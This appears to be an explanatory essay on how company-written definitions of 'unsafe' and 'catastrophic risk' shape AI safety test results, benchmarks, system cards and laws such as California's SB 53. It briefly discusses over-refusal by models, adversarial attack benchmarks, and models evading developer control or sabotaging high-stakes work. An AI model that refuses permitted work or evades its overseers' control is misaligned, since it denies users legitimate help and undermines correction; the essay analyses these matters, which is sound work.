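# How Industry-Written Definitions Shape AI Safety Evaluation

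## How a definition becomes a test result

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm, or how often it does. Most of these tests are for large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest kind, a tester gives the model a set of requests (prompts) and marks each answer by a rule. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually runs the test and uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. It publishes a selection of the results in a system card, the report that comes out with a new model.

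Marking an answer as unsafe requires a definition of "unsafe", which the developer usually also writes. Some company definitions now appear in laws and technical standards. Whether this weakens outside control of the companies depends on how a definition affects test results.

Even "safety evaluation" has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a test of specific capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, uses a broader definition in its *Issue Brief* on pre-release testing, which covers "safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors". A test of whether a model knows how to culture a dangerous virus is therefore a safety evaluation in the Forum's terms but not in Anthropic's. Usage also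 varies between professions. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) describes how AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" in different ways.

### Five steps from a word to a decision

A test result can depend heavily on how "unsafe" is defined. In an invented example, a company collects its chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts. Twelve answers break the company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product, by helping with a fraud or a weapon, for example. Another 38 break no rule in the policy but give advice that would hurt anyone who followed it, such as a wrong dose of a common painkiller. The other 950 are harmless. The model's unsafe rate is 1.2% if "unsafe" means "against the policy", but 5.0% if it means "likely to cause harm", because that definition covers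 all 50 answers.

The process starts with a definition, which states in words what the company wants to avoid. The company's own policy staff usually write it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that a team called Safeguards designs the rules for using Claude and brings in outside specialists in terrorism, child safety and mental health to look for weak spots. The same team enforces those rules. The current version, the *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12.

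A tester who has a definition of a word such as "unsafe" still needs a rule for counting violations, called an operational definition. The developer's evaluation staff normally supply it. OpenAI published an unusually clear one in the system card for its model GPT-5.6. Under the card's "not_unsafe" metric, an answer passes if it contains nothing that the relevant OpenAI policy disallows. The 38 bad answers in the invented example would all pass by that rule.

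Small choices at this stage have a large effect on the result. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of regurgitation, where a model reproduces pieces of its training data word for word, which matters in copyright disputes. Someone has to decide whether a run of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) counts or whether it takes 50, and the measured rate depends on that decision.

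Then someone chooses the test items and decides who marks the answers. OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns readers that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This choice is defensible because the company's older test had become too easy to show much progress, but it means the published percentage does not measure a user's chance of getting an unsafe answer. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's answers, with human review as a check. A developer can also borrow a benchmark, a public set of test items with a scoring method, from someone else, but it still chooses which one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024.

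In the fourth step, the developer decides what to report. The invented company's system card reads "1.2% unsafe". Readers can't recover the 5.0% figure from that, because the testers recorded the 38 answers as passes. Real reports can give just as little detail. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, recent commercial releases often report a single bias test, the accuracy score from a question set called BBQ.

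The final step is the decision that the test result triggers. Suppose the invented company has promised to hold back any model with an unsafe rate above 3%. It would sell the model if the measured rate were 1.2%, but train it further if the rate were 5.0%. Developers write most rules of this kind for themselves, though legislators have started to write some. For example, in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) interpret the EU AI Act as using benchmark results for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to help decide whether a high-risk system may enter the market.

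The influence can also run the other way, from what testers can easily measure to what the law requires. New York City requires bias audits of employers' automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for disability. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that when advocates asked about the gap, they were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Something similar happened with "toxicity." Branford and Kraft describe how the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, which relies on an automated scoring service named Perspective, became the accepted standard despite known biases. In practice, a sentence often counts as toxic because Perspective gives it a high score.

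### Construct validity

The 1.2% figure is correct as a rate of policy violations. But construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for, and the figure has much less of it when it is called an "unsafe rate" than when it is called a "policy-violation rate".

The idea comes from psychology, where testers try to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that most people know somebody who passed a driving exam and is still a bad driver. Batalis also asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but a right answer to the multiple-choice one is much weaker evidence that the reader knew. Any mistake lies in what someone claims from the score, not in the tests themselves.

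More testing would not close the gap between the two figures in the invented example. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 2.1% for the policy figure and about 3.8% to 6.5% for the harm figure, so the two do not overlap. With a million prompts of the same sort, both intervals would be much narrower, but the gap would remain because it comes from the definition, not from chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model testing, makes the general point that a benchmark can give the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover.

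Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Since the sample came from research conferences and not from system cards, loose definitions seem to be a habit that developers share with the rest of the field.

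The choice of definition affects comparisons between models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested whether safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept rank models in the same order, and found that the correlations were often weak. A buyer looking for the safest model might therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the test. The definition also affects comparisons over time. Suppose the invented company trains its next model hard to follow the usage policy, so that violations fall from 12 to 4 while harmful but permitted answers rise from 38 to 60. The unsafe rate falls from 1.2% to 0.4% if only violations count, but rises from 5% to 6.4% if harmful but permitted answers count too. Anthropic openly says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

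The policy rule still has an advantage, because two graders with a written policy will probably agree more often than two who are simply told to look for harm. A rule that counts only harm also has a defect, since a model that refuses every request would score a perfect zero. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers who apply for its grants to count excessive refusal as a failure alongside harm, and to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. The second request seems more important for readers of system cards, because if the invented company had written "1.2% of answers broke our usage policy", they would at least know to ask about the other answers.

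Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, think the field tends to skip the step where that conversation could happen. They borrow a scheme from political science that separates a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the measuring instrument, and the measurements. Under this scheme, whether the 38 painkiller answers count as "unsafe" is a conceptual dispute, which a pharmacist or a patient can join. Mostly specialists can settle operational disputes, such as whether the grading model missed three fraud answers and the count should be 15 instead of 12. When a developer goes straight from the broad concept to the instrument, the conceptual choices are still made, but in scoring code and instructions to graders, where hardly anyone outside machine learning can find them and object.

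### Narrower and wider accountability

A developer is accountable when it is answerable to outsiders who can learn what it did, judge it against a standard and impose a consequence. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency for telecommunications and internet policy, similarly treats accountability as the process of holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of their AI systems. NTIA calls evaluations and information about the system "inputs" to that process, so a test result is only an input. The outputs are consequences, which usually come from regulators, courts or the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told NTIA that assessments "are themselves not a form of accountability".

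A definition narrows accountability if it leads developers to test for fewer harms, report fewer events, or face fewer people who can contest a result, and widens it if any of these increases. In the invented example, the company tests for fewer harms because the policy rule excludes careless medical advice. Suppose a law also requires the company to tell a regulator whenever an "unsafe" answer injures someone, but lets the company define "unsafe". If a customer takes the wrong dose after following such advice and ends up in hospital, the company doesn't have to report it, because the policy rule doesn't count the answer as unsafe.

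Who can contest a result depends on who can see the evidence and publish an opinion about it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

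A single change can increase accountability in one way and reduce it in another. If the invented company switched to the harm rule and had a model do the marking under secret instructions, it would test for more harms. But critics would find the results harder to challenge, because the secret instructions would replace a published usage policy.

### The bodies and laws behind the definitions

Much of the wording comes from company safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary; three successive versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum tries to establish common practice for evaluations and, as its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* sets out, for these frameworks. Its *Issue Brief* on early best practices draws on interviews and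 workshops with safety experts from the Forum's member firms.

Two government bodies come up often. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's work.

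The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues international technical standards, including a 2022 standard on AI terminology. CEN-CENELEC, a partnership between the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

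## What counts as safety

The invented company's two figures come from two meanings of "safe". The company reports 1.2% if "safe" means that the model keeps to the developer's usage policy, and 5.0% if it means that the model doesn't harm its users or anyone else. Two more meanings are common. Safety frameworks and laws such as SB 53 are mostly about catastrophe, so for their purposes a model is safe if it would not help anyone to, say, start an epidemic. Safety engineers, who work on things like aircraft, call a system safe when people have found its hazards and keep them under control for as long as it is in use.

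### One chatbot, four verdicts

Suppose a widower starts talking to a chatbot for half an hour each evening. Its answers are always kind and accurate, but six months later he talks to it for four hours a day, no longer sees his friends and won't make a decision without asking it.

The chatbot counts as safe under the usage policy because a grader could read every answer and find no violation. Even if the policy banned encouraging dependence, there might be no single answer that broke that rule.

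It is harder to establish whether the chatbot harmed him. He seems worse off, but showing that would require following him for months and estimating how he would have coped alone, and some people would say the chatbot got him through the worst of his grief. His case is far from a catastrophe under SB 53, which counts only harm from a single incident, so even a million users like him would not meet the definition.

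Besides testing the model, a safety engineer would ask whether the app messages a user who has been away for a day, and whether anyone at the company would notice a user whose hours had grown eightfold. The same model could be safe in an app that closes after twenty minutes and unsafe in one that makes money by keeping users talking.

Developers and researchers have paid little attention to harms such as addiction and deskilling (losing a skill by leaving it to AI). In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search on the technical reports and system cards of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. These harms came up far less than hate speech, weapons or factual errors. Among about 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. A search of titles and abstracts will miss papers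 that use other words, but probably not enough to close so large a gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that testers favour harms they can see in a piece of text, and that companies have no obvious commercial reason to help people use their products less. Anthropic's grants for wellbeing evaluations are a sign of some interest in the problem.

### From usage policy to test category

Researchers who needed a list of harmful behaviour found a convenient one in the companies' usage policies.

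*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can push a model into harmful behaviour. The researchers started from what four companies forbid in their usage policies. They had GPT-4 condense the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and used it as a guide while writing 510 harmful behaviours by hand. These fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. The researchers also used their own judgement about what breaks laws or widely held norms, and made sure to include many behaviours that a search engine could not help with.

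The taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) comes from a line-by-line reading of a wider set of sources, made up of 16 policies from nine companies and eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China. It lists 314 specific risks in 45 categories. For *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,694 prompts to cover these risks and tested 22 models on them. They also checked three older benchmarks against the list. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45 categories, and SALAD-Bench, the broadest of the three, covered 32 by combining eight earlier test sets. None of the three tested for automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, or for discrimination against protected groups.

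The same taxonomy shows what a test would miss if it relied on company policies alone. No company policy mentioned harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance or worse jobs, although a 2023 White House order, since revoked, did. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a specific rule on non-consensual nudity. Policies also change. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped the 2023 policy's entries for depicting violence and for military uses. A researcher who built a test from the newer version could leave those subjects out without deciding that they were harmless.

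Government rules don't always compare well with company policies, though. The EU AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven of the 45 categories, and companies often forbade more than the law did. Some categories from Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship, yet refusing requests in those categories still raises a model's AIR-Bench score.

That score is a refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89%, and DBRX Instruct, a model from the software company Databricks, refused 15%. Refusals are easy to count but are a poor measure of harm. The models refused less often when asked for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. The scoring rule also gives zero to detailed help with a risky request, even if it comes with a warning. So a correct painkiller dose would probably score the same as the wrong doses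 in the invented example, though only the wrong ones would hurt anyone.

Both benchmarks date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models first tested on them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark. Developers also build their own tests for system cards. OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6, for example, takes its pass rule directly from company policy.

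### Toxicity, as Perspective scored it

Researchers adopted both a company's definition of "toxicity" and its tool for measuring it. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective, a free online service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition suits comment sections, but it is less clearly useful for evaluating a chatbot, which could give polite instructions for poisoning someone and get a low score.

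Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter toxic text out of training data in another 29, so the same tool could filter a model's training data and later be used to evaluate the model. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw had not followed its own definition. The published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled Perspective's training examples could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

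Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected published results. RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark that made Perspective the standard, consists of about 100,000 sentences that its makers had scored by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, but those counts give 46%. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford. Thirteen models' scores changed on the main toxicity measure, which caused 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same outputs.

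Retraining was reasonable, because slurs change and the tool had known biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, for example, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. But each update changed what counted as toxic in practice while the published definition stayed the same, and outsiders had no version number to check.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to rerun the old tests after the service ends. The same problem would arise if Anthropic updated the models that grade Claude's answers without announcing the change.

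### Which harms the tests cover

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the most recent survey of safety tests and one of the largest, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They judged that 170 test only for risks that researchers already understand, mostly with prompts fixed in advance, and that just two were designed so that they could reveal unexpected risks. In 143 of the benchmarks, the tester sends one prompt and grades one answer, so none of those could have caught the widower's case. The reviewers call their counts indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

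They also show how a refusal rate can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of AIR-Bench's self-harm prompts (97.8%) and its hate and toxicity prompts (95.1%). But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, hate and toxicity came up almost three times as often as self-harm. Multiplying the share of prompts the model didn't refuse by how often the subject came up gives about 1 bad exchange in 100,000 for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

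Developers choose which harms to write up as well as which to test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0, for nothing on the subject, to 3, for enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Some of that gap probably exists because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects.

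The trend within companies is harder to explain away. Meta reported on bias in detail for its models up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for the latest release in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The decline was uneven, and the average score for bias rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but Reuel and colleagues' interviews with developers suggest that some of the decline was deliberate. One interviewee said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies kept quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Offensive content got more attention, partly because corporate risk managers worry about it.

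The popular public benchmarks are of almost no use for assessing catastrophic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. The questions came from only six benchmarks, with more than half from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and developers test for dangerous abilities separately under their safety frameworks, so the gap is less alarming than it sounds. But without evidence on these risks from the popular benchmarks, regulators have to depend much more on tests that developers design or commission.

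### Safer, or only more capable

A safety benchmark can measure a model's general capability instead of its safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), researchers tested whether scores on dozens of safety benchmarks, across dozens of models, rose with the models' capability or the computing power used to train them. For many benchmarks the correlation was high. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety work, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

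A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models make up fewer facts, their users benefit. But outsiders can't tell from the score whether the developer put any effort into safety. A rising score is also weak evidence that risk is falling, since a more capable model can do more damage. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 could help with weapon design in ways that GPT-2 could not. Scores on tests in which someone attacks the model may be less correlated with capability, because Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's robustness on HarmBench did not depend on its size.

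### The safety engineers' objection

All of these tests examine a model's answers, but in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety can't be established from them. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, which defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe replies that accidents happen in systems that include users, operators, managers and working rules. A model that behaves consistently is reliable, but not necessarily safe. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still endanger people if someone uses it to persecute them. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

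The definition also affects who gets the blame. If safety covers only outputs, a company with clean test results can attribute the widower's dependence to how he chose to use the product. Dobbe argues that ordinary users can't be expected to spot such problems, and that developers are responsible for preventing the ones they can foresee.

A rough calculation by Yu and colleagues shows how much a test of the model alone can miss. They tested chatbots on scenarios about American teenagers who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt. A version of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%, so they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 about 14 times higher. The exact ratio depends on guesses about usage. Whether it makes GPT-5.6 less safe or only more popular depends on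 the definition of safety.

Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, arguing that claims about software's safety mean nothing without a context of use. That seems too strong. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any context, so a regulator can learn something from testing the model alone. Engineers also test components, but only as part of a broader safety assessment.

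In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vague substitutes. They argue that this speeds up the military use of AI under weaker standards, and that the industry has taken over society's decision about how much risk to accept.

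The survey by Yu and colleagues supports the claim about methods. Engineers calculate risk from how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. But 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly on a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, so in most of them an insult and a bomb recipe would each count as one failure. Carelessness would produce the same numbers, so they aren't evidence of motive.

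### One word or several

A wider definition also has drawbacks. For *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for ensuring that banks use it to lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti agreed, and pointed out that the US agency for workplace safety doesn't also have to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. There was also a political worry that if "safety" covered the ethnic mix of generated images, conservatives might turn against safety work on bioweapons too.

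Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed about the history. She said that "safety" had been a broad term from the start, and that the British government had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing about measurement. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different harms, from copyright violations to chemical weapons, and separate names would at least encourage evaluators to report separate rates. But the choice of name also affects who is responsible for testing. If "safety" means only the prevention of extinction, somebody else has to look for the widower's problem. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business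 metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

### Institutes without "safety"

The British and US governments have since dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

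An international network of such bodies also changed its name. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its 2024 mission statement described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025, MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* reported that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

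There is little public evidence that the tests changed with the names. Nelson described the British institute's remit as narrow and technical almost a year before it became the Security Institute. When Reuel and colleagues gathered their material in 2025, they left out evaluations that developers had run jointly with the institute and similar bodies, because these dealt with subjects such as biosecurity and not with social impacts. So the new British name probably describes work the institute was already doing. But the name makes it harder for critics to complain that the institute doesn't test for bias or dependence, because an institute for AI security can reply that neither is its job.

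## What counts as a risk, and how large it must be

People who agree on which harms belong under "safety" can still disagree about how bad a harm must be before a developer has to test for it. Many rules for advanced AI define risk by whether a model could help cause one of a list of terrible outcomes, rather than by combining likelihood and severity as engineers do.

These methods can rank the same dangers in opposite order. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills 400 people a year, one at a time, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the chatbot helps someone release a germ that kills 100,000. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 100 expected deaths a year from the germ, a quarter of the deaths from the advice. A company that ranks risks by expected deaths would fix the advice first, while one that works from a list of catastrophes would test whether the chatbot could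 help someone release the germ and might never look at the advice.

There are good reasons to worry about the germ anyway. The company can correct its chatbot after the first few deaths from bad advice, and the families can sue, but neither remedy would help much after an attack that killed 100,000 people. Also, nobody can reliably estimate a probability like 1 in 1,000 for an attack that has never happened.

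Company safety frameworks mostly avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. Once a model had a certain dangerous capability, the company presumed that the risk was too high unless it added safeguards. Testers can check whether a model can explain how to culture a virus, but not how many people would try it or how many of them would get the model to help. Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that critics wanted the frameworks to cover more kinds of risk and to include the probability of each. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice from that period asked developers to estimate when risks might arise, for instance as a range of probabilities.

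### How severe is "catastrophic"?

In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy gives no number of deaths, but another footnote, about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, describes events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

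American state laws set a far lower threshold. Under California's SB 53, a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly identical definitions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's rules are broader. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with the state laws and is the source for the last row of the table below.

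| Text | How severe | Listed causes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) | No figure; "catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | Lesser harms, which the company handles under its usage policy and other research |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and some other crimes; a model evading control | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
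| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No casualty threshold; one death can make a "serious incident" | The dangers in the state laws, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | No exclusions in the CSIS comparison |

CSIS concludes that the EU covers more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. That seems right for the kinds of risk, but the comparison of severity is a little unfair to the states. CSIS compares the states' definition of a catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which governs what a developer must report after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also has a lower threshold for some reports, requiring one after a single injury if the developer had lost control of the model.

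The wording also means that one company can use "catastrophic risk" in two senses. A nerve-gas attack that killed 60 people would pass California's figure, but few people would call it a threat to global systems. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. It also seems to accept the lower threshold as law. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the company's proposal for a federal bill uses the same two figures. OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

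A numerical threshold, even an arbitrary one, gives outsiders something to hold a developer to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework never defines. The framework would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work out the missing measurements later, together with the companies whose models it would be measuring. Until then, it would be hard to say that a developer had broken the rules.

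### Inside the California definition

Under the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a danger must meet several conditions to count as a risk. It must be "foreseeable and material", but the law attaches no probability to those words, so developers could disagree about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is material. The law also leaves each large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

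The 50-person figure includes both deaths and serious injuries, so a poisoning that killed two people and put 49 more in intensive care would meet the threshold. Summaries often omit this detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, opens by describing the risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths", though it gives the full wording later. Casualties and damage are counted separately, so a cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. The legislature gave no reason in its findings for choosing either figure.

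Property can be intangible, so things like stolen data count. However, the committee's analysis lists an exception for losses in the value of equity, so a model that set off a stock-market crash would have to cause $1 billion of other damage to qualify.

The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
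- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Some large disasters fit none of these. A terrorist could use a model to design an ordinary truck bomb and kill 60 people, but a truck bomb is not one of the listed weapons. A hacker might direct a model step by step as it shut down a hospital network. On a plain reading, that attack would not count, because a human was overseeing it, but it would count if the hacker had left the model running unattended.

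Accidents are a bigger gap in the definition. If a model managing a power grid with no human watching cut the supply to the wrong district in a heatwave, 60 people might die. This would fall outside the definition because an accident isn't murder or assault, and a model doing the job its operator gave it hasn't escaped anyone's control. Safety engineers would treat such an accident as a central case.

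The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to include lawful military strikes. A developer is also not responsible for harm that its model caused in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed.

The exclusion for public information probably matters most to testers. It covers anything a model tells a user that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to treat the contents of a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk. But suppose a model takes steps from 20 published papers, puts them in order and corrects the mistakes. Every fact may be public even though the finished plan exists nowhere else. The words "substantially similar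 form" suggest that the exclusion would not cover the plan, but the developer makes that judgement first, when it decides what to test and how to score the answers.

Gaps like these do less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) defends the state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. California may soon go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Governor Gavin Newsom's November proposal for baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down. If legislators tie those powers to the current definition, the state might be unable to use them after the power-grid accident.

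### Ten attacks with 45 deaths each

Suppose ten people in ten cities, who have never met, each get expert-level help from the same model and release a chemical weapon. Each attack kills 45 people and injures no one else. The attacks kill 450 people in all, but none of them exceeds the 50-person threshold, while a single attack that killed 51 would.

The developer would still have trouble arguing that its model posed no catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event, and after ten attacks that each killed 45 people, anyone could foresee one that killed 51. The definition is a poor way to count past harm, but a developer that applies it seriously to future harm should catch this case.

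The law doesn't define "single", so it is also unclear what counts as one incident. If one group had planned all ten attacks, a court might treat them as one incident with 450 deaths. Similarly, an unsupervised model that took $20 from each of 60 million bank accounts would steal $1.2 billion, but this would meet the law's threshold only if the thefts counted as one incident.

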